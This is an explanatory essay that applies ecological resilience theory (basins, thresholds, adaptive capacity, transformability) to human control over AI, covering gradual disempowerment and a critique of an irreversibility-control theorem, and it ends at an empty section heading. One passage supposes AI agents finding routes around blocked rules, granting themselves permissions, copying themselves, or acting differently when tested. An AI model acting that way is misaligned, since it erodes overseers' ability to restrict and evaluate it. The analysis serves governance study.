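# Adaptive capacity and transformability as a third notion of resilience for AI governance

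## What are the three notions of resilience?

Resilience is the ability of a system to come through a disturbance. Research on ecosystems and the societies that depend on them has given the word three main meanings. In the most traditional one, a resilient system returns quickly to normal after a shock. In the 1970s, ecologists added a second, in which a resilient system absorbs a large shock without changing into a different kind of system. Later work studied people and nature together and added a third, which includes the people who manage the system. They can change the conditions that determine which shocks are survivable, and they can build a new system when the old one fails.

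AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and technical controls that people use to steer artificial intelligence, and all three notions of resilience apply to it. A government might want to recover fast from an AI incident, to withstand a very large one, or to change its institutions so that people's control over AI becomes harder to lose. The third aim is the least familiar, and the ideas behind it come from research on lakes, forests and grazing land.

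### A lake with two stable conditions

Many lakes in farming country can settle into either a clear state with sparse plants or a murky one with frequent blooms of toxic algae. Such lakes are a main example in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004), a paper from which many later authors take their definitions. The murky state begins when farmers spread fertiliser and manure. Phosphorus, a nutrient that algae feed on, builds up in the soil, and increasing amounts wash into the water.

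The *state* of the lake is the values of a few variables at one moment, such as how much phosphorus and algae the water holds. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the lake would stay if nothing disturbed it. The *basin of attraction*, or basin, around it is the set of states from which the lake tends to stay in, or return to, the same regime (the same lasting pattern of behaviour). The clear lake and the turbid lake have different basins. The edge of a basin is a *threshold*, beyond which recovery is difficult or impossible. The lake's *stability landscape* consists of all the basins it may occupy and the thresholds between them.

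Ecologists usually draw this as a ball on a hilly surface. The ball is the present state, each hollow is a basin, and the ridge between two hollows is the threshold. Weather, chance and human decisions keep disturbing a real lake, so Walker and colleagues picture a system that moves around inside its basin instead of settling at the bottom.

The surface can also change shape. At first the clear-water basin is wide and deep and the turbid one is small. As phosphorus builds up in the soils of the surrounding land, the clear basin shrinks until it almost disappears, and the turbid basin widens and deepens. If the lake also fills with sediment, a third basin appears, in which rooted plants take over. So a lake can change basins either because a big storm pushes it over the ridge or because the ridge moves past a lake that has hardly changed. In the second case, someone who tests only the water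 may see very little wrong. Speed can also matter, because some systems tip when conditions change fast but would have survived the same change made slowly.

The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, retells the history of a small crater lake in Italy. For many centuries before Roman times the lake kept the same low productivity, although the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, and slightly altered how water reached the lake. Apparently because of this small change, the whole aquatic system, which had withstood much larger changes in its surroundings, then shifted towards a nutrient-rich condition.

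Some shifts of this sort are hard to undo. A system shows *hysteresis* when its state depends on its history, so that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clear lake turns turbid once its phosphorus inflow reaches ten tonnes a year. If the lake shows hysteresis, cutting the inflow to nine tonnes will not clear the water, and the inflow may have to fall to four. Between four and ten tonnes, the lake can be clear or turbid, depending on its past.

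Holling's evidence for multiple basins of attraction is better for fish and trees than for nutrients. Where towns had poured sewage into a lake and later diverted it, the lake moved back towards its old condition, but slowly, because nutrients had collected in the sediment. A lake with only one basin of attraction could show the same delay.

The collapse of fish stocks in the Great Lakes is harder to explain away. Before 1930, people fished intensively for sturgeon in all the lakes, for herring in Lake Erie and for whitefish in Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time and then dropped steeply, and the stocks showed no sign of recovering after fishing eased. Sturgeon grow slowly and mature late, so their continued absence proves little, but herring and whitefish should have recovered. Worsening water quality might explain some of this failure, but the herring had declined in the early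 1920s, before the main deterioration.

In a 17-year experiment, researchers varied how heavily cattle grazed. They found that in the dry cattle lands of the western United States, once trees such as mesquite are large and dense enough to take most of the soil's moisture, removing the cattle does not bring back the grass unless someone also removes the trees.

Holling admitted that his sample was biased. Few cases had long records, and some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely, mostly open ones that species could reinvade from outside. He concluded only that separate basins are "not uncommon" in closed systems, which is enough to support the lake example. Researchers have to check case by case whether a particular system has more than one basin.

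### Speed of return and size of shock

In 1973, Holling used *stability* for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and *resilience* for its ability to absorb change and persist. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he treated both as kinds of resilience and gave them their current names. *Engineering resilience* is how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

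When a storm washes fertiliser from the farmland into the lake, algae bloom, and after a while the water clears. The number of days it takes to clear is a measure of the lake's engineering resilience. Its ecological resilience is the largest pulse of phosphorus it could take and still clear at all. There is no general reason for the two to rise and fall together.

Which of the two deserves attention depends on how many basins the system has. If there is only one, the ball always rolls back, and the only question is how quickly. Holling traced the engineering view to this assumption, or to the related hope that designers can use safeguards to keep a system out of any other operating state. He granted that the assumption makes the mathematics tractable and suits a device that does one job under predictable conditions. But a lake with a second basin, or stable state, can recover well from small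 storms and still turn green permanently after one large storm.

Holling's best illustration that a system can be resilient without being stable is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and the insect was exceedingly rare between them. During an outbreak, budworms destroy most of the mature balsam fir but do less damage to spruce and none to birch. Spruce and birch then spread where fir would otherwise have crowded them out, and young fir grows back beneath them. The whole community persists partly because its populations fluctuate so widely. By Holling's 1973 definitions, it has very low stability and enormous resilience.

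Lake Michigan's trout were the reverse case. The yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed, with the trout close to extinction by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that decades of harvesting had already used up the trout's resilience without any obvious sign of trouble, and that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. We cannot test whether something else would have done so, but the claim about harvesting is easier to accept, because a small rise in deaths should not destroy a resilient stock.

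Managers can cause this sort of loss by achieving their goals. Wild herds in eastern and southern Africa used to graze the grasslands in short, intense bursts. This held back the most productive grasses, which tolerate drought badly, and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses grow. Ranchers replaced the bursts with moderate year-round grazing. Output rose and the productive grasses took over, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the land to woody shrubs. Holling wrote in 1996 that ecological resilience falls in such cases "even though engineering resilience might be great".

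Holling also looked for a counterexample, and found one in warm-blooded animals. He compared the ranges of internal temperature that different groups of animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees centigrade for cold-blooded land animals, whose surroundings vary most, about 30 for cold-blooded water animals, and about 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely. As he had expected, tighter control went with a narrower range, though three broad groups that differ in many other ways are a weak test. Birds and mammals flourish despite their narrow range. He explained this by pointing to five separate mechanisms, from sweating to burning energy for heat, that hold their temperature steady. None is very efficient alone, but they work over different, overlapping ranges, so this kind of control is sturdier than a rule that fixes one number.

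Measuring ecological resilience is much harder than timing a recovery. In 1973 Holling proposed measuring the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim above the equilibrium. The area helps determine whether a chance shift will carry the system out of the basin. The height roughly indicates how much the underlying forces would have to change before every path led to extinction. Holling acknowledged that both measures require more knowledge than anyone usually has.

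As a substitute, he pointed to a simulation of an insect population by two other ecologists, Hughes and Gilbert. They found that the sizes of surviving populations fitted a standard statistical curve, the negative binomial. If the average size is *m* and the variance is a larger number *v*, the curve gives the chance that a population is at zero as (*m*/*v*)^*k*, where *k* = *m*²/(*v* − *m*). With an average of 10 and a variance of 60, *k* is 2 and the chance of extinction is 1 in 36. With a variance of 110, it is 1 in 11. Wider swings around the same average therefore raise the estimated chance of extinction, which is somewhat at odds with the budworm example, where the population swings widely but persists. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how well the curve fits.

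### Four aspects of resilience

Walker and colleagues return to the example of body temperature. A healthy mammal's body temperature is very close to the level that would kill it, but is hard to push past that level. Describing this properly takes at least two quantities, how close the system is to the threshold and how hard it is to move. Walker and colleagues use four, all of them aspects of ecological resilience.

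| Aspect | Meaning | In the clear lake | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | The width of the basin: how far the system can change before it loses its ability to recover | The whole range of phosphorus and algae over which clear water can still return | Move the threshold |
| Resistance | How hard it is to move the system within the basin | How little the water changes when a storm washes fertiliser in | Make the threshold harder to reach |
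| Precariousness | How near the system now is to the threshold | The gap between today's phosphorus and the level at which clear water gives way | Move the lake away from the threshold |
| Panarchy | The influence of systems above and below in scale | The region's farming, and the soils that it loads with phosphorus | Manage the links between scales |

The table has no separate row for speed of return. Walker and colleagues accept that speed is related to one aspect of ecological resilience, but they reject it as *the* measure because return time misses some of the ways a system can fail. They presumably mean resistance, because Holling's engineering resilience already included resistance to disturbance along with speed.

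Selection can bring the first three aspects into a workable balance. Walker and colleagues estimate that warm-blooded animals had a hundred million years in which living near a lethal threshold favoured strong defences against crossing it. Nobody can assume that a newly built system has defences to match its risks. Fisheries and farms are recent, and the many collapsed fisheries and salt-damaged farming regions suggest that a good number lacked such defences.

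Panarchy differs from the other three because it concerns what happens outside the system under study. It draws on a model of change in four phases. A system grows, then consolidates and becomes rigid as more of its resources are tied up, then breaks down, then reorganises, possibly into something different. Walker and colleagues warn that real systems can skip phases or go backwards. Systems at every scale go through these cycles and disturb one another as they do. A market shift, an invasion or a change in the global climate can push a village or a lake into a new regime, however well local people have managed it. Walker and colleagues think that some loss of resilience somewhere is unavoidable, and that it does less harm in a small patch than across a whole landscape.

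### Adaptive capacity and transformability

In the examples so far, people mostly add fertiliser or catch fish. Holling's later writing gives them a larger role. In the Canadian province of New Brunswick, crews sprayed insecticide against the budworm from the 1950s on. Spraying saved the pulp mills in the short run, which encouraged more mills, but moderate damage kept spreading through ageing forest. In the late 1970s an inventory showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. A new law then reorganised licensing and forest management, and industry, environmental groups and recreational users began to work out a regional policy. In 1996 Holling called the path that emerged "hesitant". It came from a change in how people ran the forest, and neither the forest's speed of return nor its tolerance of insects explains it.

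*Adaptive capacity*, which Walker and colleagues call adaptability, is the collective ability of the actors in a system to manage its resilience. It applies to a *social-ecological system*, which means people, their institutions and the environment they depend on, studied as one system. Such a system has no intentions, but the people in it do, and their actions dominate what happens to it. Walker and colleagues therefore locate adaptability mainly in the individuals and groups who try to manage the system. The last column of the table lists the four ways to use it, one for each aspect of resilience. People can also change each aspect in the wrong direction, as the farmers did when they loaded the soil with phosphorus and unintentionally moved the threshold.

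The turbid lake shows why the choice among the four matters. Managers can add a chemical that binds the phosphate in the water so that algae can no longer use it. A large enough dose moves the lake back into the clear basin but leaves the stability landscape unchanged. The clear basin is still small, the turbid one is still large, and the fields keep leaking phosphorus. Managers can instead change how people use the land until the soils hold less phosphorus, which shrinks the turbid basin and expands the clear one.

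Walker and colleagues count both moving the lake and reshaping the landscape as adaptability. The first is easy to forget because reshaping the landscape is the more striking idea and the one that ecological resilience alone leaves out. Moving the lake by binding phosphate is useful, especially in an emergency, when nobody can wait for the soils to change. But a manager who only binds phosphate will probably have to keep doing it, with a new risk of failure each time. If a community can also change how it uses the land, binding phosphate gives it time to do so.

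Resilience is not good in itself. A turbid lake or a corrupt institution can be extremely resilient. Walker and colleagues say that change is sometimes desirable and that managers then have to overcome a system's resilience. They also note that groups at different levels disagree about which basins are desirable. Greater adaptive capacity therefore gives somebody more power over the system, and whether that is welcome depends on who has the power and what they want.

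*Transformability* is the ability to create a fundamentally new system, described by new variables, when the existing one has become untenable. Sometimes the bad basin is so wide and deep that neither moving the system out of it nor reshaping the landscape is practical. People may then have to make a living in a way the old landscape did not include, as ranchers in southeastern Zimbabwe did when they gave up cattle for wildlife tourism. Grass, shrubs and cattle were no longer enough to describe the system, because its income now came from visitors.

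Adaptive capacity includes the ability to widen a basin, even by a great deal. Widening keeps the same variables and makes a good combination of them easier to maintain. Transformability is the ability to replace the landscape. The line between the two is not sharp, because Walker and colleagues concede that the difference between a "closely related" system and a "fundamentally altered" one is open to interpretation, and they allow a transformed system to keep its old variables and add new ones.

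Scale also blurs the distinction between adaptation and transformation, so anyone who uses either word has to name the system first. If the farmers around the lake switched from crops to forestry, the lake would keep the same variables and its clear state would have a wider basin of attraction. The change would be an adaptation for the lake but a transformation for the farming district.

### In what sense a third notion

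Engineering resilience is how fast a system recovers from a shock, and ecological resilience is how large a shock it can absorb. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change how large a shock the system can absorb, so it is not a third measure of the same kind. One lake might be very resilient but have no competent managers, while another is in poor condition but has excellent managers with good records and the authority to regulate farms. The first lake would withstand a storm better today, but the second might do better over thirty years of rising phosphorus.

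Authors have disagreed about whether this power should count as part of resilience. Walker and colleagues' 2004 paper, which defines adaptability most exactly, does not call it a kind of resilience. It treats resilience, adaptability and transformability as three separate attributes that together determine a system's future. The main distinction is between transformability and the other two, since resilience and adaptability both concern the dynamics of one system or a closely related one.

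The Swedish researcher Carl Folke reviewed how the idea of resilience had grown since its beginnings in one branch of ecology in *Resilience* (2006), which included a table of its readings from narrowest to broadest. A summary on the site Psych Safety, also titled *Resilience*, describes three. Engineering resilience concerns return time, efficiency and constancy. Ecological resilience concerns persistence in a system with several possible states. Social-ecological resilience adds the capacity to reorganise, learn and transform, so it covers what a shock makes possible as well as what it destroys. The phrase "third notion of resilience" fits this scheme best.

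Brand and Jax (2007), whose survey of definitions appears in the anthology *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, give a compatible account of Folke's scheme. They report that an early interpretation of resilience concerned withstanding shocks while maintaining function, and a later one concerned disturbance, reorganisation and transformability.

Folke and colleagues (2010), in an essay also included in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, went further. They call adaptability and transformability "prerequisites" for the resilience of social-ecological systems and include both in what they call resilience thinking. They make adaptability in particular part of resilience, as the capacity to learn, adjust and "continue developing within the current stability domain". Read strictly, this wording leaves out something Walker and colleagues had included, which is getting back into a good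 basin after falling out of it. That is the purpose of binding the phosphate in a turbid lake. Folke and colleagues quote that 2004 definition in the next sentence, so they probably saw no conflict.

Researchers had included adaptation in resilience before 2010. Brand and Jax found that Carpenter and colleagues in 2001 and Walker and colleagues in 2002 counted a capacity for learning and adaptation among its three characteristics. The separation of 2004 was, if anything, the exception. The label "social-ecological resilience" does not guarantee the broad meaning. In a 2005 definition that Brand and Jax quote, Adger and colleagues use it for the capacity of social-ecological systems to absorb recurrent disturbances and retain their essential structures, which is ecological resilience applied to systems that include people.

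Folke and colleagues use the broad version of resilience because people and ecosystems affect each other. A lake affects farmers' choices as well as the other way round, and this feedback drives much of what happens. If resilience belonged to the ecosystem alone, the farmer or fishing crew would be an outside force that acts on it from time to time. Folke and colleagues also give a global example, in which staying within the fairly stable climate of the last 10,000 years will probably require profound social change, so persistence at one scale depends on transformation at another. We could not describe this dependence properly if we left social change out of resilience.

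Brand and Jax objected to using resilience for everything from ecological diversity to leadership and international aid. They argue in the same anthology that a concept with such a wide reach must lose specific content. Definitions of adaptive capacity show some of the confusion they feared. The Center for Resilience, in its *Resilience Definitions*, says that adaptive capacity keeps a system within a specific regime, whereas a table in *Adapting the theory of resilience to energy systems* says that it moves a system towards a new equilibrium state. An agency trying to increase its "adaptive capacity" could justify opposite policies depending on which definition it cited.

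On balance the 2004 separation is safer to reason with, even if one accepts everything Folke and colleagues say about feedback. If adaptability is part of resilience by definition, a community that adapts a lot is to that extent resilient, and we can't ask whether adapting did it any good. That question is urgent in the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, which Folke and colleagues describe. The catchment produces a quarter of Victoria's export earnings, and its people have kept adapting to change while connecting it to world markets. Meanwhile, land clearing and irrigation have raised the water table and brought salt towards the surface, so the region now faces thresholds that it may not be able to recross. Its ecological resilience seems to have fallen despite all this adaptation.

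The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform* uses the current, plainer wording and treats all three as capacities of resilience, which is the broad version of the concept. *Coping capacity* is the ability to respond to and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath, as when a household gets through a drought on its savings. The Centre also uses the term for resistance to unwanted change, including an ice cap's ability to stay clear of a tipping point. Coping therefore includes much of both engineering and ecological resilience, so the three verbs do not match the three notions one for one.

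The Centre uses "adapting" to mean adjusting to new conditions while keeping core functions intact. Its examples include drought-resistant crops, early-warning systems and new zoning rules after a flood. This sounds more passive than the 2004 definition, in which actors deliberately move thresholds, but a farmer who plants hardier crops also widens the range of droughts the farm can survive. Transforming means redesigning how a society uses resources and makes decisions, and the Centre calls it the hardest of the three to foster.

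It also warns that the capacities can undermine one another. Coping can give people time to adapt, but adaptation can prolong a harmful system that they would do better to replace. A flood wall that protects one part of a city can send the water to people downstream.

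## What would resilient human control over AI consist of?

A flood wall that protects one district against one hazard is not enough to make the whole city resilient. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) asked researchers to state "resilience of what to what", and over what period, before measuring it. For the lake districts of North America, they specified the resilience of the clear-water state to short bursts of phosphorus caused by weather or human disturbance.

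### Control of what, against what

Resilient human control over AI preserves people's ability to correct, restrict or withdraw AI systems. Correcting a system means changing how it behaves or reversing what it has done. Restricting it means narrowing what it may do or reach. Withdrawing it, which is usually the hardest, means taking it out of service while people or other machines carry on its work. The *basin of human control* is the set of social and technical conditions from which people can still correct, restrict or withdraw AI systems.

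A country inside this basin can still have AI accidents. It can also govern badly, since a government that could withdraw a harmful system but chooses not to still has control. The definition leaves open whose control counts, which is a separate dispute.

The disturbances are misuse, sudden loss of control and the gradual displacement of human decisions. Misuse means that somebody uses an AI system to cause harm, for example through a cyberattack. In a sudden loss of control, AI systems themselves act in ways that people cannot stop. These two are shocks, like a storm over the lake. Gradual displacement, in which institutions hand over their decisions to AI a few at a time, is more like phosphorus building up in the soil.

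In Carpenter and colleagues' model, phosphorus in the soil shrinks the clear-water basin and also enlarges the pulses that follow heavy rain. Dependence on AI probably has similar effects. A hospital that runs mostly on AI has fewer people who could take over, and a single failure affects more of its patients. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

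The period matters because people can increase resilience now in ways that reduce it later. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which helped early farming societies to clear forest and grow more food. Once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow could no longer keep the soil fertile. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to read scans during a staff shortage might be safer for five years but less safe over twenty if it stops training radiologists in the meantime.

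### What the basin is made of

Ecologists describe a lake by its phosphorus and algae levels, but there are no standard variables for describing human control over AI. The five in the table cover most of what people need to correct, restrict or withdraw a system.

| Candidate variable | Why control depends on it | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill | Somebody has to judge the AI system's work and be able to take it over | How well staff perform on a day without the system |
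| Dependence on AI in essential services | Nobody will withdraw a system that the power grid cannot run without | The share of a service that continues through an outage |
| Legal authority | An official needs the right to order a change and enforce it | Whether a named office can suspend a system, and how fast |
| Ability to detect failures | People cannot correct an error that they have not noticed | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
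| Concentration of power | A supplier or ministry that nobody can overrule can block a correction | How many independent bodies could enforce one |

These variables are not simply additive. Full legal authority to switch off a hospital's AI system is of little use to a regulator if the hospital can no longer treat patients without the system.

They also change at different speeds. Carpenter and colleagues compared lakes and Australian grazing land, and in both cases managers first watched the fast variables, water quality and grass. The slow variables (phosphorus in soil and mud, and the spread of shrubs) set the edges of the basin, and people took decades to understand them. Skill and law are slow variables, because an engineer takes years to train and a statute takes years to pass. In an office that uses AI, the fast variable is daily output, which could look excellent while skill declines.

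### Four aspects of resilient control

*Latitude* is the width of the basin. Suppose a benefits agency once employed 1,000 experienced caseworkers, and an AI system now drafts most of its decisions. To take the work back, the agency needs at least 400 of those caseworkers. With fewer, those who remain are too busy to train anybody, and skill keeps falling even without further cuts. The agency's latitude is the range from 400 to 1,000. It could widen that range by keeping procedures simple enough for a recruit to learn in a month, which might lower the minimum to 250.

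*Precariousness* is how close the agency is to the minimum. If it needs 400 experienced caseworkers and has 600, it can lose 200. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes how ecologists use the same subtraction to measure the distance between a slow variable and its critical value. A real agency would not know its critical value, and the obvious warning signs are ambiguous. For example, if reviewers overrule the AI system less often than last year, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading its output.

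*Resistance* is how hard it is to move a system within the basin. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, contested the use of AI in its industry and demanded protective rules. Such rules make it more expensive to let writers go, so the same fall in the price of AI displaces fewer of them. The rules do not change how many writers a studio would need to work without AI.

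Width and resistance have to be considered together. Suppose the benefits agency has 200 caseworkers more than its minimum, and strong employment rules limit its losses to 40 for every 10% cut to its budget. A neighbouring agency has 300 more than its minimum but no such rules, and loses 100 for every 10% cut. The neighbour has more room, yet it reaches its threshold after a 30% cut, while the first agency reaches its own only after a 50% cut. Carpenter and colleagues make this point with two hypothetical systems, the less resilient of which lasts longer because it is harder to change.

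*Panarchy* is the influence of larger and smaller systems, which includes help from outside. During an AI outage, the agency could borrow caseworkers from other agencies, as a region in drought imports food from the rest of the country. This works if only one agency is in trouble. If they all rent the same model from the same supplier and it fails everywhere at once, no agency will have caseworkers to lend, and the emergency plans that depend on borrowing them will fail.

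### Gradual disempowerment

Human control might also shrink without any outage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, individually sensible decisions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. On this account, the decisive factor is how much those three rely on human labour and thought.

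Kulveit and colleagues think that such systems serve people partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but more because they can't function without people. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and they have money mainly because firms need workers. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have become less responsive to them.

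If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that did not. The remedies can also make matters worse. If a government taxed AI profits to pay every citizen an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on the state for money. The state would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less political influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, which work badly unless many countries adopt them. If only some countries gave up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might belong to states whose citizens have the least influence.

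They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They don't say where the thresholds lie. They call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but without known thresholds this is an untested claim about the shape of the stability landscape.

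The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedbacks that reinforce the danger and leaves out those that would hold it back. He notes that people who lose their jobs or autonomy tend to organise, citing the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the threshing-machine riots of the 1830s and today's strikes over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls deployment more tightly.

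This objection bears on whether a basin exists, because a basin needs forces that push the system back when something displaces it. Without them, the system keeps moving away, and only its speed is in question. Kulveit and colleagues describe such forces in the present world, where a state that mistreats the people it depends on weakens itself. They claim that AI will remove these forces, and they expect AI-assisted policing to contain revolt as well. Jedlička's historical cases do not fully answer them. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. And employers and the state still needed the rioting workers for other things. He is more persuasive on timing, because most of the resistance he describes would come early, while people still have leverage.

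### Control of irreversibility

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) argue that safety depends mainly on who has the authority to make irreversible decisions, directly command critical resources such as weapons and computing clusters, and expand an AI system's own powers. On their account, safety requires that no AI system can cause irreversible harm by itself, not that AI systems are always right.

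They support this with a simple calculation. If each of *N* independent actions has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 100,000, that chance is about 10% for 10,000 actions and about 63% for 100,000. Real failures would not be independent, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, but a low error rate still does not ensure safety when the number of actions is enormous.

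To compare people with machines, Shu and Wei define the *control mass* of any decision-maker as

control mass = *λ* × *ι* × *ρ* × *φ*

where *λ* is how many decisions it makes in a given time, *ι* is their average impact, *ρ* is how many places each decision reaches, and *φ* is the fraction that it can carry out without anyone outside being able to reverse them in substance. Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1, each reaching 10 places, and that it can carry out 2% of them alone. Its control mass is 200. A human board that makes one final decision a day with an impact of 500 has a control mass of 500. If the organisation lets the AI system carry out 10% of its decisions alone, the system's figure rises to 1,000 and the board is no longer the strongest decision-maker. The numbers depend on a unit of impact that nobody has defined, though the example does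 show how a small change in permissions can matter more than a better model.

The paper's main result is a theorem with three conditions that must always hold: AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, they have no direct control over critical resources, and their authority to expand themselves grows no faster than a small rate *ε*, which outsiders fix and review. Shu and Wei conclude that the control mass of every AI system then stays below a ceiling that is always lower than the control mass of the strongest human institution.

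This does not follow, because the condition on self-expansion limits the rate of growth, not the total. An authority that may grow by one unit a year can grow by fifty units in fifty years, and so on without a ceiling. The paper's equation for *λ* has the same problem, because it adds new decisions in every period as long as computing power is available. If people supplied that power, an AI system that handled only small, reversible matters could overtake every human institution on total control mass without any AI system expanding its own authority.

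The proof avoids this problem by counting only areas "relevant" to sovereignty. But the conditions already deny AI systems authority over irreversible decisions and critical resources, so the theorem assumes the human advantage in those areas. The conditions also don't protect the human side from decline. If the board takes up fewer and smaller matters until its figure falls from 500 to 150, the AI system will overtake it while staying at 200.

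Shu and Wei also explain why the conditions are unlikely to last. An organisation lets AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools, then handle exceptions, then obtain its own login credentials. Each step saves money, and the loss of control is too spread out for anyone to notice. The theorem amounts to the claim that people keep control as long as they do not give it away. The three boundaries are still useful as a list of permissions that an auditor could start checking now.

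Each account addresses a risk that the other misses. The benefits agency could respect all three boundaries and still lose its caseworkers, because each decision not to replace someone is reversible even though the accumulated loss is not. An economy full of human workers could still be defenseless against one AI system with authority over weapons. Resilient control needs both people who can do the work and limits on what AI systems can do alone, so measuring only one of these could give false reassurance.

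### AI systems and their developers as actors

In the ecological cases, people have aims and the lake has none. With AI this division is less clean.

Companies that build AI systems have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, as Kulveit and colleagues note, so they may work to move the threshold towards everyone else. Similarly, in ecology, Carpenter and colleagues list the political power of farming, property and development lobbies among the reasons so few turbid lakes recover. Users can become a lobby too. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI and who defend its further spread. Such a bloc would help keep a society in a basin that others want to leave.

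Unlike the phosphate that a manager binds in the lake, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by taking its own actions, might respond to a blocked route by finding one that the rule does not cover. An agent that can grant permissions or start copies of itself could also change the landscape directly, perhaps only because more permissions help it finish its work. The width measured last year may then be a poor guide to this year's. Measurement is also harder than in a lake because an AI system might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

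If AI agents count among the actors who manage a system, its adaptive capacity could rise while people become less able to steer the system. It seems better to count only what people can do, including with AI tools they direct. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. Such a delegate would add to human adaptive capacity only while the people it represents could still correct or dismiss it.

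### A model or a picture?

Walker and colleagues warn that a stability landscape cannot adequately describe every system, especially one with social and ecological parts at several scales, and that even fewer systems can be described formally enough for measurement. Some systems cycle and never settle. Walker and colleagues still think people can make useful judgements in words about how near a system is to a threshold and how hard it is to move.

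By that standard, the basin of human control is a picture rather than a model. It would become a model if someone wrote equations for how skill, dependence and the other variables affect one another, and those equations passed a test against data that they could have failed. Shu and Wei have made a start with their equations, but they have not calibrated them and say sector-by-sector studies should come next.

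The picture could also be wrong, because there may be only one basin. Walker and Meyers (2004), who introduced a database of ecological thresholds, point out that a system can have different regimes with only one attractor (a state towards which the system tends). They think that whether there is one attractor or more can matter profoundly for governance. If human control has one attractor under any given conditions, a government can let dependence on AI rise, see what happens, and cut it back later if necessary, but if there are two, cutting dependence may not restore control.

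Ecologists have found this difficult to settle even for lakes. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence for multiple stable states in fresh water and found that it came mainly from shallow lakes in temperate climates. Most studies using the terminology lacked convincing evidence or suitable data. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, complain that most studies across ecology had observed systems without manipulating them, which leaves other explanations open. A change in conditions or a disturbance to the system's state can cause a shift, but Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, conclude that researchers need the same kind of experiment in either case to show that alternative states exist.

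For AI, an experiment could use many similar offices. Researchers would raise the share of decisions that AI drafts in steps, switching the system off for a day at each step to see how well the staff cope, and then lower the share again. Suppose that unaided performance collapses when AI drafts 80% of decisions and recovers only when the share falls to 50%. Between 50% and 80%, an office's staff might or might not cope without AI, depending on the office's history. If offices with the same software, staffing and rules continued to perform differently for years because of their different histories, that would be good evidence of two basins. If their performance slowly converged, there would be one basin and a long recovery, as there may have been in lakes polluted by town sewage.

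Two things could mislead the researchers. First, offices might stay dependent simply because retraining costs more than it saves. Some Australian sheep farmers similarly leave their land under shrubs because they would lose more wool by clearing it than they would gain. A subsidy might free an office held back by cost, but an office with nobody left to teach recruits would need more than money. Second, the absence of a sudden collapse would not prove much, because regime shifts can also unfold "slowly and almost imperceptibly" (Biggs et al., 2018).

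Whole countries are much harder to study, because nobody would agree to push one over a threshold to see whether it recovers. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, and comparing them would be the closest thing to an experiment. But the countries would trade, compete and buy from the same few suppliers, so a loss of control in one might well change conditions in the rest before anyone could compare them.

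## How could more capable AI make control easier to lose?

Better AI might move a threshold past an institution that has hardly changed, as phosphorus in the soil can do to a lake. Walker and colleagues draw the extreme case, in which a ball representing the system's state stays exactly where it is while the neighbouring hollow expands past it.

The benefits agency with 600 experienced caseworkers needs at least 400 of them to take its work back from AI. Suppose the AI system improves, and legislators start writing more complicated rules because the system can apply them at no extra cost. To take the work back, the agency would now need 700 experienced caseworkers. It has dismissed nobody and makes decisions faster than before, but it has gone from 200 caseworkers above the minimum to 100 below it.

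Stable output is poor evidence of safety because the agency's margin is how far it is above a minimum, and its reports don't include that minimum. The minimum matters only on days without AI, which may be years apart. Decline can also be slow even after the agency is below the minimum, because experienced staff retire one at a time.

Three theoretical papers from 2026 describe ways AI could move a threshold like this one. Two are about human skill and one is about contract law.

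### Skill that depends on practice

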